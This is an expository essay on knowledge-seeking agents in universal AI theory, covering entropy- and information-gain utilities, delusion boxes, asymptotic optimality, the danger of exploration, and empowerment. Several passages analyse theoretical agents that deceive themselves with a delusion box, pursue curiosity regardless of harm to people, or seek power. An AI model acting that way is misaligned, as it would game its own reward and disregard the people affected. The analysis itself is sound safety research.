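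A reward agent has to divide its time between exploring and using what it already knows. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that this dilemma disappears when exploration is the goal. A knowledge-seeking agent still has to plan, since some discoveries take many steps to reach, but it never has to give up reward to learn.

The designer no longer needs to specify rewards but does need a measure of knowledge, and researchers have mostly used three. With two of them, the agent values improbable percepts, and with the third, it values changes in its beliefs.

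### Valuing improbable percepts

Ring and Orseau give their knowledge-seeking agent the utility function

$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs consistent with the history. If the weights sum to one at the start and the first observation eliminates programs with three quarters of the weight, utility rises from −1 to −1/4. The horizon function is 1 at exactly $m$ steps ahead and 0 at every other step, so the agent cares only about how much it will know at that point. Adding up $-\rho(h)$ over every step would instead count an early discovery again at each later step.

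Later definitions score each percept separately. With the history and the latest action left out of the notation, they are

$$u_{\text{Square}}(e) = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e).$$

The names come from the expected values of these utilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{Square}}] = -\sum_e \xi(e)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{Shannon}}] = -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e) = \text{Ent}(\xi).$$

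$\text{Ent}(\xi)$ is the Shannon entropy of the agent's prediction, which measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the agent is sure of the next percept, 1 for two equally likely percepts and 3 for eight. The sum of squares behaves similarly, so both agents are entropy-seeking.

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA differ in how they value rare events. A percept with probability 1/1,000 has a Square utility of −0.001, and one with probability 1/1,000,000 has a utility of −0.000001, which is only slightly better. Their Shannon utilities are about 10 and 20 bits. Suppose one action leads to three equally likely percepts, while another leads to one percept with probability 0.6 and to each of sixteen others with probability 0.025. Square-KSA takes the first action because its sum of squared probabilities is lower (0.33 versus 0.37), while Shannon-KSA takes the second because its entropy is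 higher (2.57 bits versus 1.58).

The Shannon utilities of a series of percepts also add up to the surprise of the whole series, because probabilities multiply along a history and so their logarithms add. Square utilities don't add up in this way, so an agent that sums them step by step can rank plans differently from Ring and Orseau's agent, which in effect applies the square measure once to the whole series.

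The Square utility is easier to work with in practice. Aslanides and colleagues used a planning algorithm that requires the range of possible utilities in advance. The Square utility lies between −1 and 0, but the Shannon utility has no upper limit, so they had to choose one arbitrarily.

### Valuing changes in belief

Neither utility refers to the individual hypotheses in the mixture. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced an agent, KL-KSA, that does use them. Its utility is the information gain, the fall in the entropy of its beliefs after a percept:

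$$u_{\text{KL}}(e) = \text{IG}(e) = \text{Ent}(w) - \text{Ent}(w \mid e), \qquad \text{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the agent's weight on environment $\nu$ before the percept, and $w(\nu \mid e)$ is its weight afterwards. (On the AIXIjs website, Aslanides prints the Shannon and KL utilities with their signs reversed, which would describe agents that avoid learning.)

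The "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appears when we average the gain over the percepts the agent expects:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{IG}] = \sum_e \xi(e) \sum_\nu \big[\, w(\nu \mid e)\log_2 w(\nu \mid e) - w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu) \,\big].$$

Bayes' rule lets us replace $\xi(e)\,w(\nu \mid e)$ with $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$ in the first term. In the second term, $\xi(e)$ sums to one over all percepts, and so does $\nu(e)$, so we can replace one with the other. This gives

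$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_e \nu(e)\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_e \nu(e)\log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The last step uses Bayes' rule again, since the factor by which a weight changes is $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. The inner sum is the divergence of $\nu$ from the mixture, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \text{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi).$$

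Aslanides and colleagues credit this identity to Tor Lattimore. If $\nu$ were the true environment, the next percept would provide an average of $\text{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$ bits of evidence for $\nu$ over the mixture $\xi$. An action is informative when environments with substantial weight make predictions that differ from the mixture's. If all environments agree with the mixture, every divergence is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing.

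Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two parts gives a second form:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{IG}] = \text{Ent}(\xi) - \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \text{Ent}(\nu).$$

The first term is what Shannon-KSA maximizes. The second is the uncertainty about the next percept that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which environment was true. KL-KSA subtracts this second term, the noise, from the first. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses the difference as the mutual information between future sensor values and the parameters of the environment. It credits the idea to both a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues and the 2013 paper.

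### Three lamps and two buttons

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, equally likely and can look at one of three lamps, each of which shows red or green. The steady lamp always shows red under $\nu_1$ and green under $\nu_2$. The biased lamp shows red with probability 0.9 under $\nu_1$ and 0.1 under $\nu_2$. The random lamp shows red with probability 0.5 under both.

| Lamp | Chance of red under $\nu_1$ | Chance of red under $\nu_2$ | Entropy of the prediction | Average noise | Expected information gain |
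|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Biased | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The mixture gives red a probability of one half for every lamp. Shannon-KSA therefore values each lamp at 1 bit and Square-KSA values each at −0.5, so both agents are indifferent. KL-KSA chooses the steady lamp because a single observation of it will settle the question.

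The entropy-seekers are no longer indifferent once they learn something. Suppose an agent looks at the biased lamp and sees red, which changes its weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of its prediction is now 0.47 bits for the steady lamp and 0.68 bits for the biased lamp, but still 1 bit for the random lamp. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA now prefer the random lamp. KL-KSA still prefers the steady lamp, which has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.21 for the biased lamp and none for the random one.

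In the earlier two-button example, the agents choose differently from the first step. Button A pays with probability 3/4 in one environment and 1/4 in the other, while button B pays with probability 1/2 in both. With the initial weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the entropy of the payout is 0.98 bits for A and 1 bit for B, and the Square utilities are −0.514 and −0.5. Both entropy-seekers press B, which teaches them nothing, so their weights never change. A longer horizon does not change their choice, because B already gives 1 bit per press, the maximum for a button with two possible payouts. KL-KSA presses A, because it expects to gain 0.17 bits of information from A and none from B.

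If A then fails to pay, the weights become 2/5 and 3/5, and the entropy of the agent's beliefs rises from 0.92 to 0.97 bits. The information gain is about −0.05 bits, even though the agent has received evidence. A later percept can therefore make the agent less certain, even if its initial beliefs were uniform. Aslanides and colleagues state that a KL-KSA with uniform initial beliefs never has negative utility, but this is guaranteed only for the first percept and for the total gain since the start.

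*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* avoids negative values by defining the gain as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. The failed press then gives a gain of 0.21 bits. A successful press would give 0.14 bits, and the average over both outcomes is again 0.17. The two definitions always have the same expected value when the entropies are finite, so an agent maximizing expected gain would choose the same next action under either.

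Under the universal prior, however, the entropy of the agent's beliefs is infinite because the weights of long programs shrink too slowly, so the difference between two such entropies is undefined. The divergence remains finite because no weight can grow by more than a factor of $1/\xi(e)$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, therefore define the information-seeking agent using divergence, over the whole series of percepts up to the end of the agent's lifetime.

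### Noise and ignorance

In a deterministic environment the next percept is certain, so $\text{Ent}(\nu) = 0$. If the agent considers only such environments, the noise term is zero, and the entropy of its prediction equals the expected information gain. An improbable percept is then always informative. If red has probability 1/4 and the lamp shows red, the agent can discard hypotheses with three quarters of the total weight. Entropy-seeking works here because the agent is uncertain about a percept only when it is uncertain about the environment.

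A deterministic world can also surprise the agent only a limited amount. The true program is never ruled out, so if it starts with weight $2^{-1000}$, the agent's surprises can total at most 1,000 bits over its whole life. An ideal entropy-seeker will soon lose interest in a pseudo-random number generator, because it can predict every number once it has identified the generator and its seed.

Noise, however, can supply an entropy-seeking agent with information indefinitely. Aslanides and colleagues describe a tile that traps such an agent by emitting uniformly random percepts from a large set. With 256 possible percepts, the tile provides 8 bits at every step. Learning which of four equally likely layouts a corridor has would provide 2 bits only once, so the agent has no reason to leave the tile. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might similarly stare at a detuned television screen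 forever.

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, even when its hypotheses include every computable random environment. But the agent must observe a source for some time to establish that it is random. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the first toss has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After 100 tosses, the expected gain from the next one is less than 0.01 bits. KL-KSA will therefore watch the coin for a while and then leave if it can learn more elsewhere.

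KL-KSA's resistance to noise also depends on its hypotheses. Suppose we give it only deterministic programs, as in Ring and Orseau's version of the mixture. A percept then eliminates some programs and multiplies the weight of each remaining one by $1/\xi(e)$, so the divergence of the new beliefs from the old is exactly $-\log_2 \xi(e)$, which is the Shannon utility. The agent therefore treats each toss of a fair coin as information about which deterministic program is its environment, and it would watch the detuned television as long as Shannon-KSA would.

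A mixture of programs and a mixture of random environments can make almost identical predictions, so the choice between them hardly matters for AIXI. It matters a great deal for KL-KSA, because information gain depends on how much of the mixture's uncertainty is ignorance and how much is noise. Changing only the utility function from Shannon to KL will not stop an agent from watching noise if it has no hypothesis in which the noise is random.

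### Why fabricated observations teach nothing

Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows any information it would introduce. Suppose the agent is certain that it has a working delusion box and programs it to show a beach. Every environment $\nu$ it still considers possible gives the beach observation $e$ probability 1, and so does the mixture $\xi$. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, which is 1, so no weight changes.

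Orseau suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. The prediction-seeking agent does not have it, although its goal sounds similar. That agent does best when its observation never changes, and a constant observation has no value to a knowledge-seeking agent.

Ring and Orseau's Statement 4 is that "the optimal knowledge-seeking agent" will not consistently use the delusion box. Their argument again compares the weight of $Q_B$, the set of environments with a box, with that of the true environment $q_b$. Observations that the agent programs itself can help show that a box exists, but they can't distinguish between environments that contain one. Using the box therefore cannot reduce $\rho(h)$ below $\rho(Q_B)$. The agent has to observe the inner environment to reduce it further, towards $\rho(q_b)$. If the weights are $2^{-30}$ for the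 set and $2^{-1000}$ for the true environment, as in the earlier discussion of the prediction-seeking agent, the box could provide at most 30 of the 1,000 bits available.

### How far Statement 4 reaches

The "optimal" agent in Statement 4 is the informed one, which already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau replace $\rho$ with the true environment $\mu$ only where the agent predicts the results of its actions, and leave $-\rho(h)$ as its utility. The agent therefore knows exactly what it will observe after each action, but it still has a goal, which is to choose the actions that would eliminate the most hypotheses for someone who started with the prior $\rho$.

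In their discussion, Ring and Orseau go further and write that, of the four learning agents, only the knowledge-seeker will avoid using the box constantly. Statement 4 alone does not establish this, because a learning agent might have mistaken beliefs about what the box can show it.

A more general argument applies if the learning agent does know how the box works. The box computes its output from the inner environment's observation, so an agent that received the original could work out the altered version. The original is therefore at least as informative, whether we measure information by entropy or by expected gain. The inner environment has no access to the program in the box, so it behaves the same way whether or not the agent alters its observations. This means a Shannon-KSA or KL-KSA that weights every step up to its horizon equally can never do better by altering an observation than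 by leaving it alone.

This rules out any advantage from the box, but the agent may still use it. An agent that is unsure whether it has a box can learn something by trying it. And once the agent has nothing more to learn from the inner environment, all actions have the same value. Ring and Orseau break such ties by the alphabetical order of the actions, so the agent might then use the box constantly. It would lose nothing by its own measure, although its designer might have wanted it to keep watching the inner environment in case something changed.

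### A box that can toss coins

In Ring and Orseau's setting, everything is deterministic, including the programs in the box. Suppose instead that the box has a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise, and that the agent can instruct it to "show a random picture". The agent now knows the program but not the output, so the argument that it cannot surprise itself fails. With $N$ possible observations, a uniformly random picture has an entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits, the maximum possible. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA would therefore have good reason to use this box at every step. They would then observe as little of the world as the prediction-seeking agent does, but would see random pictures instead of constant ones.

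Orseau had conceded to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, that it may mistake noise for information, and that one could well call this "self-delusion". The random box is worse than the detuned television in one respect, because the agent would not have to find a source of noise in the world.

KL-KSA avoids this problem if its hypotheses include random environments. Once it is certain that the pictures are random, every hypothesis gives them the same uniform distribution, so the prediction's entropy comes entirely from noise and the expected gain is zero. The general argument about altered observations also holds for KL-KSA, because combining an observation with independent random numbers can't make it more informative about the environment.

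Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked holds for an ideal agent, which can work out all the consequences of what it knows, including the output of every program it writes. Any real agent has limited computing power and may not be able to do this. If it programmed the box to print the output of a complicated pseudo-random number generator, it could fail to predict the numbers, even though its own program determined them, and might count each one as a discovery about the world. A practical version would need some way to distinguish facts about its environment from the results of calculations it has not yet done.

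### Missing probability

Entropy-seekers can also choose poorly in worlds without noise, because the universal mixture is a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities for the next percept may sum to less than one. Leike and Hutter constructed a small example in which an entropy-seeker therefore chooses the less informative of two actions.

The agent cares only about the next percept, which is 0 or 1, and gives each of two environments a weight of 1/2. If it takes action α, $\nu_1$ returns a 0 with probability 0.1 and $\nu_2$ returns a 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise the environment ends without returning a percept. If it takes action β, both environments return a 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end. Any percept after α therefore tells the agent which environment it is in, but a percept after β gives it no information about this.

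Under α, the mixture gives each percept a probability of 0.05. Under β it gives 0 a probability of 0.5. The entropy-seeking values are

$$V(\alpha) = -2 \times 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.432, \qquad V(\beta) = -0.5\log_2 0.5 = 0.5,$$

so the agent prefers β. The formula treats the 0 that follows β as a surprise worth 1 bit, although no other percept was possible. Leike and Hutter's diagnosis is that the agent mistakes the entropy it gets from the missing probability for knowledge.

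Leike and Hutter fix this by normalizing the mixture, dividing the probability of each percept by the total for all percepts. Under α, 0 and 1 then have probability 1/2 each, and the value is 1 bit. Under β, 0 has probability 1 and the value is zero, so the agent now chooses α. Normalization preserves the ratios between percepts' probabilities, and they note that the normalized prior predicts just as well. They also prove that, with the normalized mixture, entropy-seeking and information-seeking policies within any fixed margin of the best value are limit-computable, as AIXI's are.

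Treating silence as a third percept does not help the entropy-seeker. The three outcomes of α then have an entropy of 0.57 bits and the two outcomes of β have 1 bit, so the agent still prefers β. The entropy of β now comes from whether the environment will end, which is ordinary noise. With silence included, KL-KSA correctly chooses α, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of learning which environment is true, for an expected gain of 0.1 bits. The expected gain from β is zero.

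Normalization also has a drawback, because it ignores the chance that the environment will end. In the example, α ends the interaction nine times out of ten and β only half the time, but the normalized entropy-seeker values α as if a percept were certain to follow. This does no harm to an agent that cares about a single percept, but it could harm an agent with a longer horizon, which can learn nothing more once the environment has ended.

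## What knowledge-seeking agents learn and what they risk

### Why AIXI can stop exploring too early

AIXI explores only while it expects the information to bring more reward. Hutter conjectured that this was enough for AIXI to perform as well as possible in the long run, at least on average, in every computable environment. Orseau disproved this in 2010. His result covers any agent that maximizes expected reward under a fixed Bayesian prior, and it holds even if every possible environment is deterministic. The key step in the proof is showing that the agent eventually stops exploring.

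*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an agent with two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky button gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky button never giving a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible starting step $i$. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step and normalized so that a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1. Trying the risky button at step 0 then has a value of at least $0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.45 = 0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for always pressing the safe button.

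Suppose the agent presses the risky button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Another press would be worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1 \approx 0.455,$$

so the agent goes back to the safe button and stays there. If the risky button starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will never find out, and will earn half of what it could. The same arithmetic shows that a failure at any step from 9 onwards has this effect, so the agent gives up after at most ten failures.

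Two definitions make "as well as possible in the long run" precise. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ after the history before step $t$, and let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class considered,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

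An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a button that gives a reward with probability 2/3 and one that gives the same reward with probability 1/3. Under the strong definition, the agent's probability of pressing the better button must approach 1. The weak definition allows the agent to keep returning to the worse button in bursts forever, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to zero.

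Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, not from the start. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns nothing afterwards counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

### What a knowledge-seeker learns

Knowledge-seeking agents do better when judged by their own utility. Orseau proved in 2011 that his entropy-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Leike and Hutter report that both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent have this property in all deterministic computable environments. Optimality here is measured by the agent's own utility, so these results do not guarantee any reward.

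The proofs rely on a limit to how much a deterministic world can surprise an agent, so no plan can keep surprising it forever. Since the agent always chooses the plan from which it expects the most surprise, it must eventually expect almost no surprise from any plan. A reward agent has no such guarantee, because it can wrongly reject an untried plan and never receive evidence of its mistake. A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to try such a plan because it is uncertain what will happen.

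Orseau and colleagues also proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, including in random environments. AIXI in general learns only the value of its own policy.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove a similar result for a related agent, and their argument shows why curiosity has this effect. The true environment contributes one term to the weighted average of divergences that makes up a plan's expected information gain, and no term is negative, so

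$$w(\mu \mid h)\; \text{KL}_{\text{plan}}(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{IG}_{\text{plan}}].$$

With probability 1, the weight on the true environment stays above some positive number forever. Once no plan of a given length has much expected information gain, the mixture therefore predicts almost correctly for every plan of that length. For example, if the true environment has weight 0.2 and no six-step plan has an expected gain above 0.01 bits, the divergence between the true environment's distribution over observations and the mixture's is at most 0.05 bits for any six-step plan, including those the agent never follows.

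This guarantee covers only plans that begin from the agent's current situation, so the agent may not know what would have happened if it had turned left a year ago. The guarantee would also hold after an accident that left the agent with a blank input forever, because the result of every action would then be easy to predict.

An entropy-seeking agent that stays with a source of noise has no such guarantee, because it learns only the correct probabilities for the noise.

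### How close a program can come

No program can compute these agents exactly, but for finite horizons the near-optimal versions are limit-computable, which means a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer.

For example, to estimate a string's weight under the universal prior, a program can run all other programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing the string. The running total never falls, and it converges to the true weight. The agent estimates conditional probabilities as ratios of two such totals, so its estimates can rise or fall, but they still converge. For a finite horizon, the value of each plan is therefore also limit-computable.

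As with AIXI, an agent allowed a margin of error does not have to decide between actions of almost equal value. For exactly optimal knowledge-seekers, Leike and Hutter prove the weaker result that a machine could converge on the right action if it had an oracle that told it which programs eventually halt. They expect that nobody can improve this bound.

### Experiments in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues ran the first experiments comparing AIXI's variants, although Orseau and colleagues had already tried KL-KSA on toy problems. The agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid of empty tiles and walls with one dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever an agent stood on it. Agents lost 1 point for walking and 10 for bumping into a wall. They observed only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so the dispenser looked the same as an empty tile. The researchers scored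 the knowledge-seekers by the share of the maze they explored and averaged the scores over 50 runs.

Even here, the agents could not evaluate every possible future, so each planned six steps ahead and estimated the value of its options from 600 randomly sampled futures. Each also needed a small set of hypotheses, because even a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts. The researchers built two model classes by hand. In one, the agent knew the whole layout except the location of the dispenser, which left 100 hypotheses. In the other, it did not know the layout and kept separate beliefs about each tile.

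KL-KSA explored the most with both models, but its lead with the location model was narrow and came from the way the program breaks ties. The dispenser's location is the only unknown in this model. After finding it, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stay on the dispenser because its random payouts (0.81 bits of entropy per step) are the only remaining source of surprise. KL-KSA has nothing left to learn, so all actions have the same value and it wanders at random.

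The tile-by-tile model gives the agents much more to learn, and KL-KSA won by a wide margin with it. In the illustrated run, it found the dispenser by about step 36 and moved on. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still revisiting tiles to refine its estimates of their payouts. The reward-seeking agent effectively stopped exploring at about step 150 with either model. In one larger maze it settled for a poor dispenser and never found the better one, much as Orseau's theorem would suggest.

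With a discount factor of 0.99, the six steps that the agents plan ahead carry only about 6% of the total weight they give to the future, and covering 95% would take about 300 steps. The experiments therefore could not test whether a knowledge-seeker will give up small discoveries now for a large one much later. The hand-built models also gave KL-KSA the correct distinction between ignorance and noise, which an agent with a universal prior would have to learn from experience. The mazes contained nothing that could permanently harm an agent.

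### Adding information-seeking to a reward agent

A designer who wants both reward and thorough exploration can make an agent switch between two objectives. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this with a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that shrinks towards zero. If some plan has an expected information gain above $\varepsilon_t$, BayesExp behaves like KL-KSA for one effective horizon, a period containing all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight. Otherwise it takes one reward-maximizing step and checks again.

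BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its effective horizon grows more slowly than time. It pursues reward only when it has little left to learn, so its choices are then close to the best possible. The share of its time spent on bursts of exploration approaches zero because the information to be gained runs out. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version by replacing both of its policies with near-optimal ones.

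BayesExp cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal, because its value drops every time it commits to a long exploration. No deterministic policy can meet this standard in all computable environments, but a random one can, since an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will explore infinitely often even though the probability goes to zero.

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, uses this freedom. At each step it considers the most informative "expedition" of every length $m$, including expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

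$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\text{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\text{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant. If it selects none of the expeditions, it maximizes reward. The upper limits add up to exactly 1 over all lengths and starting points, so the probabilities never exceed 1 in total.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal. They use a prior with finite entropy, $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ up to a constant, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a fixed level, Inq would keep completing that expedition and gain more information than the prior's entropy allows. All the exploration probabilities must therefore go to zero. Because these probabilities depend on expected information gain, no expedition is informative in the limit, and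 Inq can predict the result of every plan up to any fixed length. The proof requires that the agent not become ever more far-sighted as it ages. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, and the researchers suspect that no agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal if the condition failed.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to select that expedition three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36, so the overall chance is at most 1 in 46,656. The theorem is about behavior in the limit, so it allows exploration this slow. In experiments with the same maze software, Inq did about as well as BayesExp on 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids.

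Asymptotic optimality is a poor guide to early performance. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, weighted by the agent's beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. This method is weakly asymptotically optimal and AIXI is not, but Aslanides and colleagues found that Thompson sampling usually earned less reward than their approximation of AIXI.

### Why enough exploration is dangerous

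Inq and BayesExp explore more than AIXI does, but Cohen and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that there is reason to limit exploration. They prove that in a dangerous world, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

The argument requires that the true environment contain no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent faces some recognizable situation infinitely often but carries out a certain plan there only four times, it cannot distinguish the true environment from a second one that behaves identically until the fifth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. In the second environment, the best available value is 1 whenever the situation recurs, but the agent's own value stays below 1, which contradicts its asymptotic optimality. The same reasoning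 applies to any finite number of attempts, so the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, a result called the "Try Everything" lemma.

One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions.

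If an agent keeps trying a plan that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that it stops meeting recurring situations in which some plan would destroy it with at least a fixed probability. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time.

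The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. It argues that anything able to act freely in the physical world can nearly always find some way to damage itself, so an agent that cannot must have lost much of its capacity. But the definition also fits an agent that has made itself invulnerable, or one whose precautions keep improving so that each attempt is less risky than the last. The theorem does not establish that such an agent is worse off, or when an agent will be destroyed.

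A delusion box that always delivers a reward of 1 would be a heaven, so the theorem does not apply to an agent with a reliable box. But if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, its value must approach the best possible value, which is 1 as long as the box remains available, so it has to end up using the box or something equally rewarding. Ring and Orseau could show only that a reward agent will use the box if it comes to believe in it strongly enough, whereas an agent like Inq explores until it does.

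Cohen and colleagues respond to the danger with an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human, and watches what happens. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and stops handing over control, although it could still meet with disaster while pursuing reward. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed the mentor. It also outperformed Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps.

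### Traps a knowledge-seeker knows about

Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This does not formally contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem about curiosity and destruction, because that theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal for reward, and KL-KSA ignores reward. The imaginary heaven also has little effect on KL-KSA's choices. A hypothesis with weight $2^{-20}$ can add at most $20 \cdot 2^{-20}$ bits, or about 0.00002, to the agent's expected gain, no matter how good the world it describes is.

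KL-KSA avoids a trap because being trapped would prevent it from learning anything else. Suppose its current room still holds 2 bits of information and has a lever. The agent believes that pulling the lever will destroy its sensors with probability 0.9, leaving a blank input forever, and otherwise open a second room with 3 more bits. Finding out which happens provides 0.47 bits. If the agent pulls the lever immediately, it expects $0.47 + 0.1 \cdot (2 + 3) = 0.97$ bits in total. If it studies the room first, it expects $2 + 0.47 + 0.1 \cdot 3 = 2.77$ bits.

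A sufficiently far-sighted KL-KSA therefore leaves the lever alone until it has learned everything else it can from the room. It then pulls the lever, despite a 90% chance of disaster, because it has no other way to learn more. If it were certain that the lever was a trap, it would learn nothing from pulling it and would be indifferent between pulling it and leaving it alone. The agent thus avoids a known trap only while it has something else to learn. KL-KSA is no better than any other agent at avoiding a trap it does not suspect.

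This also explains why BayesExp and Inq are at risk even though they borrow KL-KSA's way of exploring. Once the agent has learned all it can from the room, pulling the lever still has an expected information gain of 0.77 bits. BayesExp's threshold eventually falls below that, and the agent pulls the lever even if it already gets good reward where it is. AIXI would weigh that reward against the risk and might well leave the lever alone.

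### Whether a knowledge-seeker suits general AI

Ring and Orseau suggested that the knowledge-seeker may be the best suited of their four agents to general AI. It needs no teacher to hand out rewards, and it gains nothing by deceiving itself. The theorems strengthen their case by showing that a knowledge-seeker also explores properly, unlike AIXI.

The obvious objection is that such an agent values only information. In the maze, KL-KSA walked past the reward dispenser, the only thing there its designers valued. Such an agent would drain a lake to see what was at the bottom if it expected to learn more that way than by watching the lake. Harm to people nearby would count against the plan only if it reduced how much the agent expected to learn.

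The agent also does not favour the knowledge that people want. It values a bit of information about the cause of a disease no more than a bit about the position of a grain of sand. If its hypotheses differ about every grain on a beach, it may learn far more by its own measure from studying the beach than from studying medicine. Human scientists choose questions partly for their importance, which information gain does not measure.

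Ring and Orseau compared agents by whether they would use a delusion box, and the knowledge-seeker has a real advantage on this test. But the test shows only that an agent would keep observing the world, not that it would be useful or safe. Adding a reward to direct the agent's curiosity brings back the original problem, since Inq is curious but would still use the box.

### Empowerment and power-seeking

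Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it can bring. They extend this concern to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the situation that results. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, while an agent whose actions all lead to the same outcome has zero. Empowerment is usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it with a variational lower bound.

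The argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi write $\zeta$ for its current mixture of policies and $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy, and derive

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \sum_i \text{KL}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i).$$

As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence between them goes to zero. The paper concludes that variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, so an agent that improves its policy also maximizes its empowerment.

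The conclusion does not follow, because as the divergence goes to zero, the estimate of empowerment becomes accurate, but empowerment itself need not increase. For the agent in the locked cell, a perfect estimate is zero bits. The formula maximizes over ways of estimating empowerment, not over places the agent could go, so it gives the agent no reason to leave.

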